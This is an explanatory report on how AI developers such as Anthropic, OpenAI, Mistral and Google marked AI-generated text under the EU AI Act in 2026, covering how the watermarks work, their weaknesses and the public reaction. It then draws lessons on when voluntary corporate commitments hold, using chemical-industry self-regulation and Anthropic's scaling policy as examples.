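Only six of the sixteen companies that signed the White House pledge also signed the marking section: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral, which had not signed the pledge, signed the section too. Some of the other ten pledge companies, such as Palantir, have no well-known public generator of text or images. But Amazon, Apple, Adobe and Stability AI make generative tools and were not on the list of signatories. Neither were xAI and Midjourney. Their absence isn't evidence that they broke the law.

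### California's law leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, was due to take effect for AI developers on the same day as the European duty. It covers images, video and audio but not text. Developers of systems with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in such content, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool.

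California's law covers the same media as the White House pledge, so it mostly requires what the large developers had already promised. The EU's law also covers text. A company that marks ChatGPT's images everywhere and its text only in the EU would therefore match the two laws' requirements quite closely.

### Anthropic marked Claude's text worldwide

Anthropic first described its watermark in an update to its help pages, which Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, took as a sign that the watermark was a compliance measure and not a new feature. On 14 August the company published a longer explanation, saying that it was using a version of Google's SynthID-Text and that users could not turn it off.

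Anthropic said it watermarked Claude's text to comply with the AI Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and said it would keep evaluating other approaches. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to separate European use from the rest, it could therefore stop marking text elsewhere without contradicting anything it has said.

Separating the regions is probably harder than it sounds. For instance, an American company might use Claude to answer questions from customers in Germany, and Anthropic may see only a request from an American server. OpenAI faces the same difficulty but avoided much of it by letting business customers decide for themselves.

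Older Claude models had until December to comply. By 3 December Anthropic listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, including Claude Opus 3, so by its own account it seems to have met the deadline. New models also carry the watermark through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Six of the older models are an exception, because their text may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes certain default settings. One of these settings, *temperature*, controls how random each word choice is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely word, which leaves little randomness for a watermark to use and probably explains at least part of the exception. The exception affects developers who build their own products more than people using the Claude app, because ordinary users of the app don't adjust these settings.

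### OpenAI marked ChatGPT's text in the EU

In September OpenAI was still telling customers about watermarks only for images and audio. On 5 October it announced a text watermark called textGrain. Over the following weeks, it would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for EU users on free and paid plans. API customers anywhere in the world could turn it on for some models, but it would be off by default.

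OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", Rijo reports, and that starting regionally gave it room to learn. It also described text watermarks as an early technology with significant limitations, and noted that people still disagree about their benefits and responsible uses. These are reasonable grounds for a gradual release, but OpenAI chose to begin exactly where the law required it to, so its plan is not evidence that it would have released the watermark voluntarily.

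**How textGrain differs.** Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, explained how textGrain works in an interview with *China Science Daily* (2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold" next. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. But each key favours one of the two words, so a detector with that key can check whether a text contains more favoured words than chance would produce.

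In Aaronson's proposal, the key and the preceding words fully determine each word choice, so the model can give nearly the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. textGrain leaves part of each choice to chance. It measures how much of the model's randomness, or entropy, the watermark uses and sets a limit on that amount.

More variety weakens the signal. A text made up only of choices like Li's would need about 34 of them before the expected 70% of favoured words could be distinguished from the 50% expected by chance, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the key determined every choice, seven would be enough, because the chance of seven accidental matches in a row is one in 128.

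In texts about psychology, OpenAI detected its watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. It reported "substantially lower" rates for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss of quality when it ran benchmarks on its Astra model with the watermark on.

Editing weakens the mark quickly. When OpenAI replaced 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms, detection fell from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. The drop is steep because a word still counts only if it and the words before it that determine the pattern are all unchanged. In SynthID-Text, the pattern depends on roughly the previous four words. If all five words must be unchanged, random edits to 10% of a text leave 59% of its words that still count, and edits to 25% leave only 24%. textGrain may look back over a different number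 of words, but the same problem applies.

Editing a quarter of a 300-word text means changing about 75 words. Many students won't bother to do that by hand, but software can do it in seconds. The Code requires marks to keep working under common operations, and Wilson Sonsini lists paraphrasing as one of them. The drop to 17% makes it doubtful that textGrain meets this requirement for 300-word texts, unless regulators accept that nothing better is feasible.

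Li also warned that settings tuned for English cannot be used unchanged for Chinese, because vocabularies and writing habits differ. The same may be true of some of the EU's 24 official languages.

A start-up that offers a writing app in Europe has to mark its text even if the app runs on OpenAI's API. OpenAI lets API customers choose whether to turn on watermarking, and presents this as a way for them to decide how it fits their own obligations. This fits the law's division of responsibility, but a start-up that forgets the setting, or has never heard of it, will produce unmarked text. Anthropic avoids this problem by giving customers the watermark automatically.

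### What the other developers do for text

Google had less to change than its rivals because it was already watermarking Gemini's text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the watermarking covers Gemini's consumer products, which don't include everything that other companies build on Google's models. Some text from those models may therefore not carry a mark.

The French AI company Mistral published its own watermarking method on 2 December, the day the grace period ended. *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a watermark that picks each word by a rule mathematically equivalent to Aaronson's. To avoid repetitive answers, the system holds several sets of keys and secretly chooses one for each request. Its detector, TextOrca, calculates the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested.

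In Mistral's tests on 256-token answers, the detector found 91% to 95% of watermarked responses at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. It did better than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain when the researchers set each method to reduce variety by the same amount. Mistral ran this comparison itself, so others need to repeat it, but the result makes it harder to argue that text watermarks can't work on passages of about 200 words. The publication alone doesn't establish that all of Mistral's products now use the method.

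Meta and Microsoft both signed the marking section of the Code and so committed to watermarking free-form text above the threshold. Microsoft's cloud service passes on Claude's watermark, and OpenAI said in October that it was working with cloud partners on its own watermark, but it is unclear whether text from Meta AI or Microsoft's Copilot assistant carries one.

There is even less evidence on xAI, which did not sign the Code but has the same legal duty if it offers its chatbot Grok in the EU. TIMEWELL (2026), a company column, described Grok and ChatGPT as slower than their rivals to mark text. It is a weak source and was last updated on 6 November, before the grace period ended.

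| Developer | Signed the Code's marking section | Text marking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | All listed Claude models, worldwide |
| Google | Yes | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 |
| OpenAI | Yes | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, announced in October; optional in the API |
| Mistral | Yes | Method published on 2 December; use in products unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Unclear |
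| Microsoft | Yes | Claude text through its cloud service; its own products unclear |
| xAI | No | Unclear |

OpenAI's entry is uncertain because the evidence does not establish that every eligible user had the watermark by 2 December. In October the company promised to add it over the following weeks, and TIMEWELL's November update described its status as "EU-first, rolling out".

The deadline also arrived before some of the rules for judging compliance were finished. 凤凰网 reported on 2 December that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marks and on detailed rules for making detectors work together. For now, a regulator could fine a company with no watermark much more easily than one with a poor watermark.

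### How people reacted to Claude's watermark

Google's text watermark attracted little public attention in 2024, but many Claude users objected within days of Anthropic announcing its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues call this reaction, to their knowledge, the largest real-world test of how the public responds to AI watermarks. They identify four recurring complaints in online discussions involving thousands of people: that the watermark makes text and especially code worse, that it secretly identifies users, that it is useless because it is easy to remove, and that nobody can avoid it.

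The last two complaints contradict each other, and neither is correct as stated, because a watermark can survive light editing but not a full rewrite. Tests of SynthID-Text also give little support to the complaint about quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected claims that watermarks degrade AI writing.

Some users had the more practical worry that the watermark would make their own work look machine-written. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a communications team that drafts a press release itself and then has Claude tidy, translate or format it. The risk is greater with translation, which carries the mark throughout, than with light proofreading, which may leave too little of it for a detector to find.

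Nemecek and colleagues cite a Business Insider report of users cancelling their subscriptions in protest. They also mention a program advertised as removing the watermark, which received more than 10,000 "stars" (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

OpenAI had feared this kind of backlash since 2023, when nearly 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The law was supposed to make rivals mark their output too, but the grace period let older systems stay unmarked until December, and ChatGPT's text had no watermark until at least October. In August, a Claude user who hated watermarking could therefore still switch to ChatGPT, much as in the survey question.

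Outside Europe, people can still choose a provider that doesn't mark its text. Anthropic marks text it generates for a user in Chicago, but OpenAI by default doesn't. Because Anthropic applied a European duty worldwide, in the American market it is in roughly the position that OpenAI had worried about.

How much this cost Anthropic is unclear. The reports of cancellations do not include a total, and people who cancel in protest are far more visible than people who don't care. GitHub stars are also a poor measure, because they take almost no effort to give and many come from curious people who never use the program. Anthropic kept the watermark and extended it to its older models over the following months, so any losses were evidently not large enough to make it look for a quick way to stop. The survey's 30% may have been an overestimate of what people would do. But Anthropic had a legal duty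 in Europe and no ready way to limit the watermark to that region, so keeping it is weaker evidence of small losses than it would have been if Anthropic had been free to drop it.

### What can outsiders check?

Nemecek and colleagues think much of this argument happened because nobody outside Anthropic could test the product. Research on SynthID-Text mostly supports the company's assurances, but it covers the published method running on other models. Anthropic could use different settings, which outsiders cannot inspect. The researchers consider this lack of verification, not watermarking itself, to be the governance failure.

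They sort the disputed claims by what would settle each one. Outsiders could test only one of Anthropic's assurances about Claude, that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Anyone can inspect the characters in an answer and count the tokens on a bill, and so far the results agree with Anthropic's claim.

Researchers need the company's help to test other claims. They would need answers from the same model with and without the watermark to find out whether it harms Claude's writing, and access to the detector to find out how often it marks lightly edited human writing. Nemecek and colleagues argue that both would take little effort to provide, since a setting turns the watermark on or off and the detector already calculates a score.

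The researchers also want companies to disclose whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text. A company might do this for code, where a watermark is hard to detect and can occasionally cause errors. Users would probably welcome it, but the law also requires marking for code, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the watermark was weak or missing. Publishing the cut-off for predictability would not reveal the secret key, and the researchers see no reason to think it would make the watermark easier to remove.

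A third group of claims, chiefly about privacy, would remain unverified even if a company released all of this. Anthropic states that nobody can trace its watermark to a person or organisation. Only an independent audit of the company's keys could confirm this, and no body yet exists to accredit such audits. There is also no agreed test for comparing watermarks, and no common way to check a text against several companies' detectors.

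Since September, Anthropic has begun offering its text detector in a private preview. Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that need to check their own output. Anyone can use Anthropic's separate checker for content credentials in files for free. OpenAI has also opened its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case. It said it kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

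Access for researchers closes part of the gap. An approved group can now generate text with Claude, edit it and measure how often the detector still finds the mark. It can also run human essays that Claude has proofread through the detector, which would give the first independent estimate of how often the press team in Axios's example would have a problem. It could run tests in several languages too. But each company decides who gets access, so critics need its approval to check its claims.

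OpenAI's optional API setting may help outsiders more than the company intended, because customers can compare the same model's answers with the watermark on and off. This comes close to the matched outputs that Nemecek and colleagues asked for, and it does not require the detector. The comparison would not settle how the watermark affects ChatGPT, which may use different settings from the API, but outsiders cannot do the same with Claude because they cannot turn its watermark off.

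OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues want detectors to report a score, because someone facing an accusation currently can't tell a borderline result from an overwhelming one. But a score would also help a cheater, who could keep changing an essay and checking whether the score drops. Giving scores only to accredited researchers, one of the compromises Nemecek and colleagues suggest, would avoid most of that risk but would not help the person accused.

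A person whose writing is flagged as AI-generated is in the weakest position under the current arrangements. If a university gets access to Anthropic's detector and it flags a student's essay, the student may be unable to run the test independently. Anthropic built the detector, set its threshold and decides who can use it. The company warns that a match is "not fully conclusive", but it can't ensure that a university committee will read the warning. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want a way to dispute a result that does not depend on the vendor alone.

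The Code may help with one of the remaining gaps by requiring signatories to make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can use a standard interface, put a readable signpost in the content that identifies the detector to use, or join a shared detection service. Plain text can't easily carry a signpost without the hidden characters that Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't use, so a standard interface or shared service seems more likely for text. Either could let an approved fact-checker submit an article once instead of asking Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI separately. Each company would still hold its own keys and set its own threshold.

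## When do voluntary commitments hold in practice?

The chemical industry tried voluntary commitments long before AI developers did, and researchers have studied the results for decades. Its main programme, Responsible Care, resembles the provenance pledges in that competing companies accepted the same broad promises, judged their own progress and faced few consequences if they fell short.

### Responsible Care

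The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after accidents such as the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to keep reducing pollution, but each could decide by how much. Companies assessed themselves every year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

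In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used federal data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Members owned roughly a third of the facilities.

For each facility, the researchers added up releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, because the government's threshold for emergency action after a spill is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for the alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit. They counted a firm as improving if its emissions fell relative to that estimate from one year to the next.

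Firms that joined tended to pollute more than their peers, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large cuts while falling behind its competitors.

King and Lenox's study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect, though that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

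King and Lenox suggest that membership in the chemical industry's programme worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell careful firms from careless ones. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme was set up, so the programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. If so, a poor performer could gain from joining without cutting its emissions any faster.

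### Did outside certification help?

From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to be certified by independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either.

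One likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system and set no limit on what a plant could emit. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, describes this arrangement. It can't be the whole explanation, because in two careful studies cited in the draft, facilities certified under ISO 14001, an international standard that also covers management systems, cut pollution more than others. Responsible Care may also have had less left to add by then, since laws already covered 75% of its original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

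An audit of AI marking could make the same mistake. An auditor could confirm that a company belongs to C2PA and has a written process for signing files, even if a simple upload test would show that viewers never see a label.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, we cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the cut.

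The programme did better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before certification became compulsory. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

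The same weak programme worked better for accidents than for pollution, plausibly because members had their own reasons to keep the promise on safety. A company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

### A safety framework that changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a closer comparison because it is also a voluntary public promise by an AI developer. Anthropic publishes the successive versions, so anyone can see what changed. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, rather than marking.

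Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

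Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (effective 24 February 2026) dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it can't commit to on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have strong safety measures.

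Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

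The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

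Still, Williams and Freund came to see the new version more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. The old promise had also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But they also found that, under the new measures, Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

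The collective action problem is real, but the footnote shows that Anthropic knew about it when it made the earlier promise. Its mistake was to let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund say that many readers thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company took a similar step in November, even though it had dropped its pledge nine months earlier. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also met one of its non-binding goals, on finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months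 early.

So a company can act responsibly without a binding promise. But outsiders could not have counted on the November pause, and pausing general release is narrower than the old promise to pause training. Anthropic also decides when the pause ends.

### What can hold a company to its word?

Even without a specific law, a public promise can have legal and commercial consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that by 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission had treated some companies' broken promises as deceptive and had warned that it would watch what generative AI companies said in public.

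Vague promises are hard to enforce this way. A company that said it was "working toward attaching" information to its files can point to almost any engineering work as evidence that it kept its word. Specific statements about a product are easier to test. Meta, for example, advised that a negative result from its detector made an image "unlikely" to be from its AI. If a company announces new terms before acting on them, as Anthropic did, it is also harder to argue that it misled anyone about its current policy.

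Buyers can make a voluntary commitment binding by writing it into a contract. A government department could refuse to buy an image generator unless the supplier agreed to sign every file, and could end the contract if the signing stopped. This would give the supplier a strong reason to sign that customer's files, but it wouldn't directly protect people who see pictures from a free chatbot.

Investors can question managers, vote against directors or sell their shares. They can sometimes sue over misleading statements, but they generally have to show that the statement mattered to their investment. Few people would value a large AI company differently because some of its images lacked metadata, so investor lawsuits are probably the weakest legal way to enforce marking commitments.

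It is unclear whether the Federal Trade Commission, a buyer or an investor has ever used these powers over a provenance pledge. Concern for reputation has had mixed results. After the press revealed OpenAI's text watermark in 2024, the company published its reasons for withholding it and continued to withhold it for two more years. Most platforms that Indicator tested labelled a larger share of AI files after its first audit, although new laws were also approaching.

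Regulators can make voluntary promises more credible even without enforcing them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a promise to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to do so, which is a problem if a pledge is meant to reform the worst companies.

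### The case for voluntary action

Voluntary action lets companies find out what works before a law fixes the method. A law based on the best-known detection tool in early 2023 might have required every developer to offer something like OpenAI's classifier, which OpenAI withdrew within six months. Without such a law, Google could try out a text watermark and publish the method, which Anthropic later adapted to comply with the EU's marking duty.

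Companies also wrote the C2PA standard without being legally required to, and the EU later asked for the same kind of signed metadata in its Code of Practice. If companies had waited for a law, regulators would have had to invent a common format or require marks that other companies' software couldn't read. Wang and colleagues add that acting voluntarily lets companies aim for something better than the lowest legal risk and use one approach across countries with different laws.

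Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and Williams and Freund say that these served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep promises they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions. This suggests that some organisations mean what they promise and that pressure leads others to make promises they don't mean.

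This is a strong case for letting companies experiment, but a weaker one for relying on their pledges. C2PA existed before any of the provenance pledges, so they had little to do with its creation. Even once a method works, a company in a voluntary system still decides when and where to use it and what to tell the public, as OpenAI's long delay over its text watermark shows.

Disclosure is a problem even for companies that publish a lot. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had dropped a promise about its next safety level. The company's page on past versions did not highlight the change, though it linked to a marked-up document that discussed it. The Elections Accord likewise let each signatory choose what to report about marking.

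Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. They recommend precise commitments that fit each company's business and that the public can verify, for example through a report six months after signing. Companies could accept these terms voluntarily, but they would lose much of the freedom that makes a pledge attractive to them.

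### Four conditions

The cases suggest four conditions under which a company is likely to keep a voluntary promise: the company gives up little by keeping it, outsiders can check compliance, rivals are bound by the same terms, and breaking the promise has consequences.

On financial grounds alone, a company should keep a promise if doing so costs less than the expected penalty for breaking it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that outsiders discover the breach. In an invented example, keeping a promise costs 6 a year and a discovered breach costs 20. If outsiders discover one breach in five, the expected penalty is 4, so the company saves money by breaking the promise. If they discover two in five, the expected penalty rises to 8 and keeping the promise is cheaper.

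Companies are more likely to keep a voluntary commitment when doing so does little harm to their business. Members of Responsible Care, for example, did better on accidents, which hurt them directly, than on pollution. Marking images also does fairly little harm to an AI developer's business, partly because most customers have less reason to hide that a picture came from AI than a student has to hide the source of an essay.

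Checks have to measure what the company promised. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law made plants report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Among the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues found the lowest scores for protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Some of those companies may have had good security and kept the details private, but the public could not tell them apart from companies that had done nothing.

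How much a firm loses by keeping a promise depends partly on what its rivals do. In the two-firm example used earlier for text watermarks, a firm lost far more by marking its text when its rival did not. Anthropic gave the same kind of reason for dropping its general promise to pause. But shared terms are not enough, because a firm can still gain by secretly breaking them. Members of Responsible Care all had the same codes, yet they improved no faster than other firms.

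The nuclear industry shows how consequences can strengthen self-regulation. American operators set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which a detailed study cited by King and Lenox judged highly successful. The institute twice passed findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator's power may not fully explain the difference in results. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes generally rely on impartial checks and either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

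| Commitment | Cost to the company | Can outsiders check it? | Are rivals bound? | Consequence for failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care on pollution | Probably substantial | Yes, through federal data | Only fellow members | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
| Responsible Care on accidents | Partly offset by avoided damage | Partly | Only fellow members | Expulsion, plus the cost of an accident | Members probably had fewer accidents |
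| Nuclear operators' safety programme | Eased by weak competition | Yes, by the institute and the regulator | Yes, mostly | The regulator could close a plant | Judged highly successful |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Potentially very high | Partly | No | Mainly reputation | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Google's image marks | Low | Increasingly, through public checkers | Partly | Mainly reputation before August 2026 | Strengthened |

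These conditions come from a handful of cases, none of which isolates one condition from the others. Companies sometimes act even when several are missing. Google watermarked Gemini's text in 2024, and low cost may have been enough there. The other three conditions matter much more when a promise is expensive to keep, as Anthropic's could have become.
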